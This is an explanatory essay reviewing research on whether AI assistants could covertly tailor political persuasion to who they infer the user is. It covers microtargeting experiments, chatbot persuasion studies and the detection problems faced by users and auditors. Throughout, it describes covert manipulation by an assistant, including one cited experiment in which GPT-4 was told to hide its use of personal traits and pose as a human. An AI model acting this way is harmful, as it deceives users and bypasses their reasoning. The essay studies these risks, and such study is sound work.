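# Could AI assistants covertly tailor persuasion to who they think the user is, and how would it be detected?

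## What covert tailoring would consist of

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model together with the instructions, memory and filters that a company builds around it. People ask assistants about politics, money and health, and an assistant can adjust each answer to the person asking. An assistant would be covertly tailoring persuasion if it tried to persuade different people with different arguments, chosen according to who they seemed to be, without their knowing.

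Suppose two users ask an assistant whether their country should adopt a carbon tax, which charges for fuels according to the carbon dioxide they give off. The first writes in long, careful sentences, mentions a graduate seminar, and last week wanted help with a petition against a pipeline. The assistant tells her the tax is a good idea because polluters should pay for the damage they do and the revenue can go to poorer households. The second user asks between two queries about his haulage firm, and a month ago he wanted a summary of a speech about cutting red tape. The assistant tells him the tax is a good idea because businesses will find the cheapest way to cut emissions, the tax can replace many regulations, and the government can use the revenue to lower income tax. Nothing in either answer is false, but neither user named a party or asked for a case in favour, and each would probably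 be surprised to see the other's answer.

For this example to describe a real danger, four things have to hold together:

1. The assistant infers who the user is, from writing style, from earlier conversations or from the question itself.
2. Something gives the assistant a reason to use the inference for persuasion, such as an instruction from the business that deploys it or a habit it acquired in training.
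3. The tailored answer persuades better than a generic one, meaning the single message that would do best if everybody received it.
4. The user does not notice.

An assistant may form an accurate picture of a user and never act on it, or act on it and fail to persuade. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines an incentive as a behaviour's tendency to increase the reward a system receives during training, and notes that a system may not pursue its incentives, for instance because it had too little data or training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards (its efficacy).

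But how much the assistant gains by tailoring depends on how well it guesses who the user is, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all users resemble the student and half the haulier, and support for the tax is measured from 0 to 100. The fairness argument moves students by 6 points and hauliers by 3, while the market argument moves students by 2 and hauliers by 5. The best generic message is then the fairness argument, which averages 4.5 points. An assistant that always identifies the user's group can give each group its better argument and average 5.5, a gain of one point. An assistant that guesses at random averages 4, which is worse than sending everybody the fairness argument. It has to guess correctly two times out of three to match that generic message. If the fairness argument were stronger for both groups, knowing more about the user would add nothing.

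### Agreeing with the user and moving the user

Tailored persuasion, as in the carbon tax case, keeps the conclusion fixed and varies the argument for it. It is easy to confuse with accommodation, which most researchers call sycophancy. An accommodating assistant shifts its answer toward what the user already seems to believe, so it would have praised the tax to the student and criticised it to the haulier.

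Sycophancy and tailored persuasion can start from the same guess about who the user is. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes accommodating an opinion the user has voiced from accommodating the user's identity alone. Accommodating identity alone takes more steps, because the model has to hold a stereotype about people with that label, infer what such a person would think about the issue, and then shift toward that view. Tailored persuasion would also need the stereotype and the inferred view, but the assistant would use them to choose an argument that such a person is likely to accept for a conclusion that someone or something else has settled.

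Accommodation tends to leave people with the views they already had, perhaps held more confidently, while tailored persuasion pulls people with different views toward the same one. Tailored persuasion therefore matters more to anyone who wants to win a vote. It is also harder to detect, because a researcher who records only whether each answer favours the tax will catch accommodation but see nothing unusual in the two answers above. An assistant could also combine the two by conceding a few small points to each user and holding firm on the main one.

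Some shifts are what the user asked for. A student who requests the best conservative case for a carbon tax, for example, has no reason to object to getting it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that related research treats adaptation to context as "steerability", a model's capacity to adopt a community's norms and perspective when someone deliberately directs it to.

Much other adaptation is helpful. An assistant should use plainer words with a beginner than with an economist, while keeping the claims and reasons the same. Cases where the content should also change are harder to judge. The haulier has good reason to want to hear about diesel prices, and an honest answer would include the unwelcome fact that his fuel bill will probably rise. An answer designed to win his agreement would omit or bury that. A useful test is therefore whether the assistant selects the information users need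 to judge for themselves or the information most likely to persuade them.

OpenAI draws a similar line in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style may adjust to unspoken cues, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction and should not "quietly drift based on vibes". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an October 2026 revision added guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. That understanding makes answers more useful, but a model could also use it to tailor persuasion.

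### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, which is benign, the persuader is open about their goals, the evidence is sound, and the person can think the argument over and reject it. Manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a type of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away.

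The carbon tax answers fit neither description well. Their arguments are true and would survive scrutiny, which points to rational persuasion, but their hidden goal rules that out. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The answers are covert, but whether the haulier's dislike of regulation is a vulnerability or just one of his values is open to argument. Susser and colleagues do take a broad view of what others can use to steer a person, including particular hopes and desires as well as fears.

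Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. It also covers the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for fair democratic persuasion, under which persuaders may not appeal to reasons they do not themselves accept. A campaign that promotes the tax to one voter as redistribution and to another as deregulation may well fail that condition, even if every sentence is accurate.

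An assistant cannot give every argument and must put one of them first, but that does not excuse choosing the arguments or their order to move a particular person. A natural defence of tailoring is that, since some selection is unavoidable, there is nothing wrong with starting with the argument that suits the listener. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes to how a choice appears, meant to steer people without forcing them) argue along the same lines. A good reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that passengers on a packed train will bump into each other whatever they do, but this does not entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

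*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which supplied the framework for the DeepMind definitions, acknowledges that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since many ordinary exchanges contain some of each. An investigator can still establish whether the arguments change with the user's apparent identity, which is a factual question, and leave until later the debate over whether a particular case counts as manipulation.

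### What the user may not know

Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Susser and colleagues also require that the person could not easily find out by trying. On either view, an assistant could hide the persuasive goal, the tailoring, or both from a user.

Suppose the assistant in a shopping or news app looks neutral but has instructions to promote a carbon tax. If it makes the same pitch to everybody, its goal is hidden but it isn't tailoring. If it also adapts the pitch to each user without telling them, both the goal and the tailoring are hidden. A political campaign's chatbot with the candidate's name at the top has an open goal, but it can still tailor covertly. It might talk about pensions to one visitor and policing to another, based on a guess about their age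 and politics, without telling either of them. Hidden goals and hidden tailoring need different remedies, because a label such as "this chatbot works for the campaign" reveals the goal but not the tailoring.

Covert tailoring can arise without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on systems that learn to influence people in this way, and even the company that trained such a system might not know. They also warn that covertness is hard to measure. The obvious method is to ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people can be wrong about how a system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

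### The parties and what each can see

The developer, the company that trains the model, usually bases part of that training on human ratings. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the assistant's model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This reinforces whatever raises the scores, including behavior nobody intended.

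The operator is the business or campaign that deploys the assistant. It instructs the assistant mainly through the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, says that operators often do not follow conversations live, and tells the model to assume by default that users may not see the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which calls the operator the "developer", describes a similar arrangement with one more layer, in which OpenAI can insert its own messages above the operator's and the operator may not know about them. OpenAI has since replaced this version, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new one similar in philosophy and in practice. A company that runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both the model's developer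 and the operator.

Assistants can also draw on memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. When ChatGPT's memory launched in February 2024, it stored details that users told it to save. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a later redesign meant to keep track of preferences and context over time. Because memory is part of the product rather than the model, the same model can answer differently in a new account than in one with two years of history.

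| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, its own hidden instructions, the model's internal workings and full written reasoning | What the user goes on to think or do |
| Operator | Its own system prompt, and any conversation records it keeps | The developer's hidden instructions, the model's full written reasoning |
| User | Their own messages and the replies | Hidden instructions, the replies other people get |
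| Outside auditor | Replies to test accounts, and conversations that users agree to share | Hidden instructions, training data, most real conversations |

The user is in the weakest position to detect tailoring, because tailoring is a difference between answers and the student has only her own. An auditor (a researcher, journalist or regulator who tests the assistant from outside) can collect many answers and compare them, but seldom knows what instructions produced them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Anthropic publishes its system prompts and other laboratories keep theirs private. These are the laboratories' own prompts, not the ones that operators write. Companies also have little reason to give auditors access. Carroll and colleagues point out that studying a live recommender system's effect on people generally requires the owner's permission, which owners rarely give when the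 results could embarrass them.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard tool is the randomised experiment, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, so any sizeable difference in opinion afterwards must come from what each group saw. A control group does not get the treatment under study. In Akbulut and colleagues' design, participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, spend at least five turns talking to a model whose system prompt gives it a covert goal, and rate the belief again. The control group turns over information cards instead. Those cards also favour one side, so the comparison measures the conversation's effect relative to slanted reading, rather than relative to nothing at all.

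An experiment that compares a tailored chatbot with no chatbot can show that the chatbot persuades, but not that tailoring contributed. To test the effect of tailoring, the experiment must also include a group that gets an equally good generic message.

Most studies report results in percentage points, which on a 0 to 100 opinion scale are points on the scale. If the control group averages 50 and the treated group 55, the effect is 5 percentage points. Other studies use standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation makes results comparable across different scales. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

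The spread also determines how many participants a study needs. Researchers need about 400 people per group to detect a 5-point effect, assuming a standard deviation of 25 and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a one-point advantage of tailored over generic messages, as in the toy calculation above, they need about 9,800 per group. Asking for participants' opinions beforehand reduces both numbers, but a study of a few hundred people that finds no benefit from tailoring may still have been too small to detect one.

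## Do tailored political messages beat one good message for everyone?

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a persuasive message for someone based on several of their traits. It became a public worry because of Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and used data from millions of Facebook users. According to Open Rights Group's *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica*, the firm claimed that it had thousands of data points on each American voter and could use them to manipulate how people voted.

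Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years. Its closing letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), confirms that the firm bought personal data in bulk, more than 130 billion data points by one estimate. But the firm built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and its staff were uneasy about the influence its leaders claimed in public. The regulator also found that the firm took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

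None of this proves that the ads failed, but it leaves little evidence for the claims. Trump's victory doesn't support them either, because he might have won without the ads, and if the ads did help, they might have helped just as much if every voter had seen the same one.

### The most that targeting can add

Write *e*(*i*, *m*) for the number of percentage points by which message *m* moves person *i*. A campaign that knew all these numbers could send each person the message that moves that person most. Compared with a campaign that sends everybody the single best message, it would gain:

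gain = average over *i* of ( max over *m* of *e*(*i*, *m*) ) − max over *m* of ( average over *i* of *e*(*i*, *m*) )

This is the average over people of each person's best message, minus the average effect of the single best message.

Like the carbon tax calculation, this hypothetical example has two equal groups, here young and old voters. A message about jobs moves young voters by 6 points and old voters by 2, while a message about hospitals moves young voters by 2 points and old voters by 5. Sending everyone the jobs message, the better of the two overall, moves voters by an average of 4 points. Sending each group the message that works better for it raises the average to 5.5 points, a gain of 1.5.

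Now suppose the jobs message moves the young by 6 points and the old by 4, while the hospitals message moves the young by 4 and the old by 3. The young are still easier to persuade and the messages still differ in strength, but the jobs message works better for both groups. Both campaigns therefore send it to everyone and get the same 5 points, so targeting gains nothing.

Targeting therefore helps only when different messages work best on different people. If the effect on a person is that person's persuadability plus the message's strength, so that *e*(*i*, *m*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*m*), the same message works best on everyone, and targeting gains nothing however much people vary in persuadability.

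Political scientists had reason to expect only a small gain from tailoring. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) starts from research that consistently finds political ads have small effects that vary little from person to person. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reviews experiments whose results differ even on a single topic. In one, Republicans were more certain that humans cause climate change after reading about the potential profits from green technology than after reading about regulation. In another, conservatives who read an argument based on economic efficiency did not become more supportive of climate policy.

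The formula also assumes that a message reaches only the people it is meant for. Ads often reach others, which can lose a candidate votes. Druckman describes an experiment in which Spanish-language ads won candidates support among bilingual viewers and lost it among people who spoke only English. An assistant's reply goes to one person, so an operator has less reason to worry about alienating others.

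### Choosing from ads that researchers had already tested

The experiment closest to the formula is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, which Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues published in 2023. They first tested which ads persuaded which people, then applied what they learned to a new group. *Study*, from MIT News, describes their method; several of them work at MIT.

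The first phase, in 2022, had more than 23,000 participants, each in a study of either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or a universal basic income. A control group got only basic information about the policy, and everyone else watched one of many video ads for it. The researchers then trained a statistical model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person.

In the second phase, more than 5,000 people each got either the basic information alone, an ad picked at random, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad that the model picked for them based on one to four of their traits.

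When all the ads argued for the same policy, the ones the model picked were about 70% more persuasive than the single best ad. Targeting by one trait, such as party, worked as well as targeting by a combination, such as ideology, age and moral values. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," said David Rand, one of the researchers, referring to the use of several traits rather than to targeting in general. The gain varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign. According to Druckman, the ads in that experiment covered several issues instead of one, and the targeted ads did no better than the best single ad.

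The 70% advantage is relative, so the absolute difference can be small. If the best single ad moves people by 3 points, the targeted ads would move them by about 5. Druckman also reports that the targeted ads were 200% more persuasive than an ad chosen without testing, which means three times as persuasive. Together, these ratios imply that if an untested ad scores 1, the best single ad scores about 1.8 and the targeted ads score 3. Nearly two-fifths of the improvement over an untested ad therefore comes from finding a good ad and showing it to everyone.

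Extra traits may have failed to help partly because there was too little data. Druckman counts 26 messages, which leaves fewer than 900 viewers for each. Dividing those viewers by four yes-or-no traits would leave about 55 people in each group, far too few to tell which ad is a point or two better. A statistical model can partly make up for this by using data from similar groups. Few real campaigns could collect even this much data. Rand contrasts politics with selling widgets on Facebook, where the company learns whether each person bought one and can keep adjusting its targeting. A campaign seldom finds out whether an ad changed anybody's mind.

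### Letting a language model write to each reader

A language model needs no stock of ads, because it can write a new message for every reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this in 2023 with GPT-4, then the strongest model open to the public. Their 8,587 American participants each reported ten traits: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Chance then put each participant into one of four groups:

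- The control group read no message.
- The generic group read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote without any information about them.
- The correctly targeted group read an argument that GPT-4 wrote from one, three, five, seven or nine of their traits.
- The falsely targeted group read an argument that GPT-4 wrote from traits that were not theirs.

For the targeted messages, GPT-4 was instructed in the system prompt to use the traits to choose its arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them, and to pose as a human. This made the experiment a fairly direct test of covert tailoring, because readers could see that a message argued for something but not that its author had information about them.

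The table gives the movement toward the message's position, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Issue | Correct traits | No traits (generic) | False traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

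Overall, correct targeting did slightly worse than the generic message (4.83 points versus 6.20). The P value for the difference was 0.226, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 23 times in 100 if the two kinds of message were equally good. That P value implies a rough range for the true effect of tailoring, from 3.6 points worse than generic to 0.9 points better. A small benefit is possible, but a large one does not fit the data. On China and NATO, the generic message did better by a statistically significant margin.

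Giving GPT-4 more information did not help either. Each additional trait added an average of 0.13 points, which Hackenburg and Margetts could not distinguish from zero, and no single trait was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to the targeted messages than younger people did, but one such result is weak evidence when so many subgroups are compared.

GPT-4 wrote a new version of what Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic "best message" for each reader, and nobody checked which versions worked. Tappin and colleagues' best ad, by contrast, had won an earlier test. If the tailored messages had been compared with the strongest of a few hundred generic messages tested by a campaign, tailoring would probably have looked worse.

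Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why knowing the reader did not help. The strongest case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or its training on human ratings may have pushed it toward the most common view within each group, so that it addressed every Democrat as a stereotypical one, which could put people off. Readers were in fact 3 percentage points more likely to identify a message as AI-written when it was correctly targeted than when it was generic.

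#### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

J. D. Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study how to fit messages to people's psychology, objected in a letter to the journal. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered two complaints in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

One was that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. In the original experiment, readers of correctly targeted messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. The two researchers had also written that their result was probably a lower bound on what language models could do, and they denied that they had concluded personalisation doesn't work.

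The other complaint was that the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological characteristics, so a null result was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts found this puzzling because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes, and campaigns can look these up, unlike a voter's personality.

That answer is good for a campaign with a voter database but weaker for an assistant, which sees how a person writes and reasons and may have months of their earlier conversations. Teeny and Matz could be right that more detailed information about the reader would help, but the exchange produced no experiment to test this.

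#### A test with more statistical power

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried harder to find a benefit from tailoring. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 participants, and one on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the position each participant had just reported. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 wrote after seeing their answers about age, religion, income, occupation, party and much else.

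The persuasive treatments generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and customising the message had no detectable further effect. The experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 to 2 points, so a one-point advantage might have gone undetected. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge this and add that tailoring to background information that is harder to get might still make a difference.

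The comparison was also narrower than it looks. GPT-4 had information about which side the reader was on even when it wrote the generic message, and that may be the most useful information on a divisive issue. The tailored and generic messages also made much the same arguments and differed mostly in presentation. When the researchers used another model to summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries from the two groups overlapped heavily. Argyle and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it separates customisation from the quality of the argument. But an assistant that gives the student an argument about fairness and the haulier one about deregulation changes the argument itself, which these experiments barely tested.

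A personalised message can do no better than a generic one because neither persuades. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which parents read a personalised letter about climate change from a "future child", a letter from an unspecified future person, or a plain set of facts. The two letters did about equally well (P = 0.68 for support for climate policies and P = 0.82 for donations). Neither beat the facts, so the experiment offers little guidance on whether tailoring helps a message that does persuade.

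### Matching a message to the reader's personality

Psychologists who tailor messages to personality have reported more success, using different methods. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tailored messages to a single trait, openness to experience. People high in openness seek out new experiences, while people low in it are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

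Simchon and colleagues ran four studies in the UK, one with 440 participants and three with about 800 each. Every participant rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5 and completed a personality questionnaire. Two of the studies used real Facebook ads, which a language model had scored for their appeal to people high in openness. In the other two, GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT rewrote ads to appeal to people either high or low in openness.

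The researchers then measured the gap between each reader's openness and each ad's, in standard deviations. For every standard deviation of gap, ratings of the real ads fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other. Ratings fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

These effects are tiny on a five-point scale. Simchon and colleagues argue that tiny effects matter in close elections, and estimate that correcting a typical mismatch would win over 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they counted people as won over if their rating of the ad rose above the midpoint of the scale, and someone can find an ad fairly persuasive without changing their vote. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects a larger problem is that campaigners misjudge how an ad will affect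 people unlike themselves, and so waste much of their persuasive power when they choose what to run.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven experiments with 1,788 participants. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants saw the two side by side and marked which they found more effective. A person one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned toward the extravert's ad by 0.40 standard deviations. Ads matched to openness (0.36) and conscientiousness (0.29) had similar effects, but agreeableness had no significant effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effects shrank to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness.

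Matz and colleagues also tested other traits and subjects, including five arguments for climate action, each written for people who care most about a particular moral value, such as fairness or loyalty. In the iPhone experiments, though, participants chose between an ad for their own kind of person and an ad for the opposite kind. Their choices can show that people prefer the ad that fits them, but not whether that ad would beat a good ad for everybody or whether it changed anyone's opinion.

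Later work found that the matching effect was inconsistent. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for Chinese readers high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, vaccination messages for conscientious people. The content of the messages may explain why. The smartwatch ad for open people focused on creativity and individuality and neglected what the watch does, while the ad for less open people covered health data, calls and payments. Matching was much more reliable in the next study, where the researchers required every version to mention the same features.

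Xu and colleagues also found framings that people preferred whatever their personality, such as a sociable tone for a music festival or a kindly one for a charity appeal. For vaccination, people generally preferred the down-to-earth message to the artistic one by 0.8 to 1 standard deviation, which is larger than the matching effect for conscientiousness, at about 0.7. In the formula, this general preference belongs to *b*(*m*), the strength of the message, so a persuader can exploit it without knowing anything about the reader.

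### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what they compared tailoring with, which traits they used and what they measured.

| Study | Traits | Compared with | Measured | Result for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Mostly demographic and political | Best of many tested ads | Support for a policy | About 70% better with one policy, little or no gain with several issues |
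| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political | New generic message | Support for a policy | No advantage |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political | New generic message | Change in attitude | No demonstrable advantage |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Poorly matched ads | Rated persuasiveness | Small advantage |
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone ads | Personality | Ad for the opposite personality | Preference between ads | Advantage for three of four traits |

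Whether tailoring appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts' generic message moved people by 8.37 points, their correctly targeted messages by 5.62, and their falsely targeted ones by 0.96. The difference between the correctly and falsely targeted messages was large and statistically significant. If they had compared only those two, they could have reported a clear success for tailoring on that issue, even though the generic message moved people more than either.

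Other comparisons do not address this question. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that participants chose personality-tailored ads written by an AI about as often as ones written by human experts, 51.1% to 48.9%. Both sets of ads were tailored, so this result does not show whether tailoring helped.

Tappin and colleagues' result is harder to explain away, because their targeted ads beat a strong generic one. The most likely explanation is that the researchers had better evidence of what worked. Their model used data on how thousands of people responded to particular ads, while GPT-4 had only a list of traits and what it had learned in training about such people, with no feedback when it was wrong. An assistant that infers a user's party and chooses an argument to match is in GPT-4's position, unless its operator also gives it evidence of what has persuaded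 similar users.

It is less clear whether personality is a better basis for tailoring than demographics. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations, which found a positive average effect (a correlation of 0.17). But the personality experiments described here also used the easier comparisons and the softer outcomes, so their better results may not be due to personality at all. A fair test would tailor the same political message to personality for some readers and to demographics for others, give a third group a strong generic message, and ask everyone's opinion before and after.

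People can also like a message without changing their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that the two often go together, but that improving people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes. Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings with a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which rated persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Squaring that figure shows that ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions, so a fraction of a point on a rating scale is poor evidence of any shift in opinion. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described conflicting findings on tailoring, and treated perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

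Metson points out in *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring* that most research on microtargeting relies on survey experiments, so researchers know little about its effect on what people do. Survey participants also pay more attention to a message than they would on a busy evening at home. A tailored message might do relatively better at home if it caught the eye of people who would ignore a generic one. It might also do worse if they recognised it as targeted, although Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that warnings did not remove the advantage of tailoring.

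These experiments used GPT-3, the early ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models people use now, so their failures to tailor well are not a guide to current systems. Newer models may model different people's beliefs more accurately and make fewer clumsy appeals to stereotypes. Tailoring has also become very cheap. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Teeny calls the result "the industrialization of influence".

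However, a better model also writes better generic messages, and the benefit of targeting is how much more persuasive the tailored message is than the generic one. If one argument is the strongest for nearly everybody, a more capable model will find it sooner, and tailoring will then add little. Tailoring would become more valuable only if newer models found arguments that appealed strongly to some people and weakly to others, and could predict who would respond to which. For a one-off message, they would have to do this without seeing the reader's reactions. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a one-off message, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found only a small effect in conversations.

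## Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

A chatbot can respond to the objections a user raises, whereas an advertiser has to guess them in advance. If a haulier says a carbon tax would put him out of business, the chatbot can bring up tax relief for small firms.

The largest test of whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive in conversation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin, who had each run one of the experiments on one-off messages, led the study in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. It collected 76,977 responses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000.

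Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

### Giving the model information about the user

The researchers tried three methods of personalisation:

1. They added the participant's first rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
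2. They trained models further on data that included these ratings and explanations, along with nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would move a person most, and gave it all the same information. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model picked one.

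Averaged over the three methods, personalisation made the chatbots 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average chatbot condition moved people by 9.4 points, so knowing the user made a chatbot about 5% more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts' earlier experiment on messages could not distinguish a slight benefit from a slight harm, but these experiments had much more data and clearly show a small benefit.

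Other changes did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personalising, averaged over the three methods | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Asking the model for facts and evidence, instead of only asking it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a reward model pick the replies of openly available models | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
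| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. An update to a commercial product therefore increased persuasion about eight times as much as knowing the user did. Reward models added about 0.63 points with commercial models, less than with open ones, perhaps because a commercial model's draft replies are more alike and leave less to choose from.

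Persuasion came mostly from facts. Each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so knowing the user had roughly the same effect as one and a half extra claims. Two strategies that depend heavily on the listener are moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the other person's experiences before making a case. Both were less persuasive than the plain instruction to "be as persuasive as you can".

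Adding claims reduced accuracy. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was less accurate but no more persuasive.

The unpersonalised chatbots could also adapt to the user, because every reply gave them information. Once the haulier has complained about his fuel bill, a chatbot with no profile of him can use that too. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added benefit of having information in advance. Some of the advantage of conversation over a written message may come from adapting along the way, although a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts. An advance profile might help more when the user says little or the assistant has only one reply.

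The researchers also gave the models information that participants had supplied. An assistant may have to guess it, though perhaps from a much fuller record. Personalising through the prompt also costs almost nothing, so a campaign that already had a chatbot would have little reason to turn down a 5% improvement.

### Personalised chatbots against human opponents

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a much larger figure. Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. Because the comparison is with humans, the figure doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation alone.

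*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared models with human persuaders. It included two comparisons from Salvi's study: GPT-4 with personal information against humans, and GPT-4 without it against humans. Because both comparisons are with humans, neither isolates the effect of knowing the user on GPT-4's persuasiveness.

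If a human debater moved people by 5 points, GPT-4 without personal information by 8, and GPT-4 with it by 8.4, the personalised version would beat the human by 3.4 points. Only 0.4 of those points would come from personalisation. An 81.2% rise in the odds of greater agreement is also smaller than it sounds, since it would raise a 50% chance to about 64%.

In 2025 there was still reason to doubt that models were generally more persuasive than people. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. Only one of their twelve comparisons involved personalisation, so they had little evidence about its effect.

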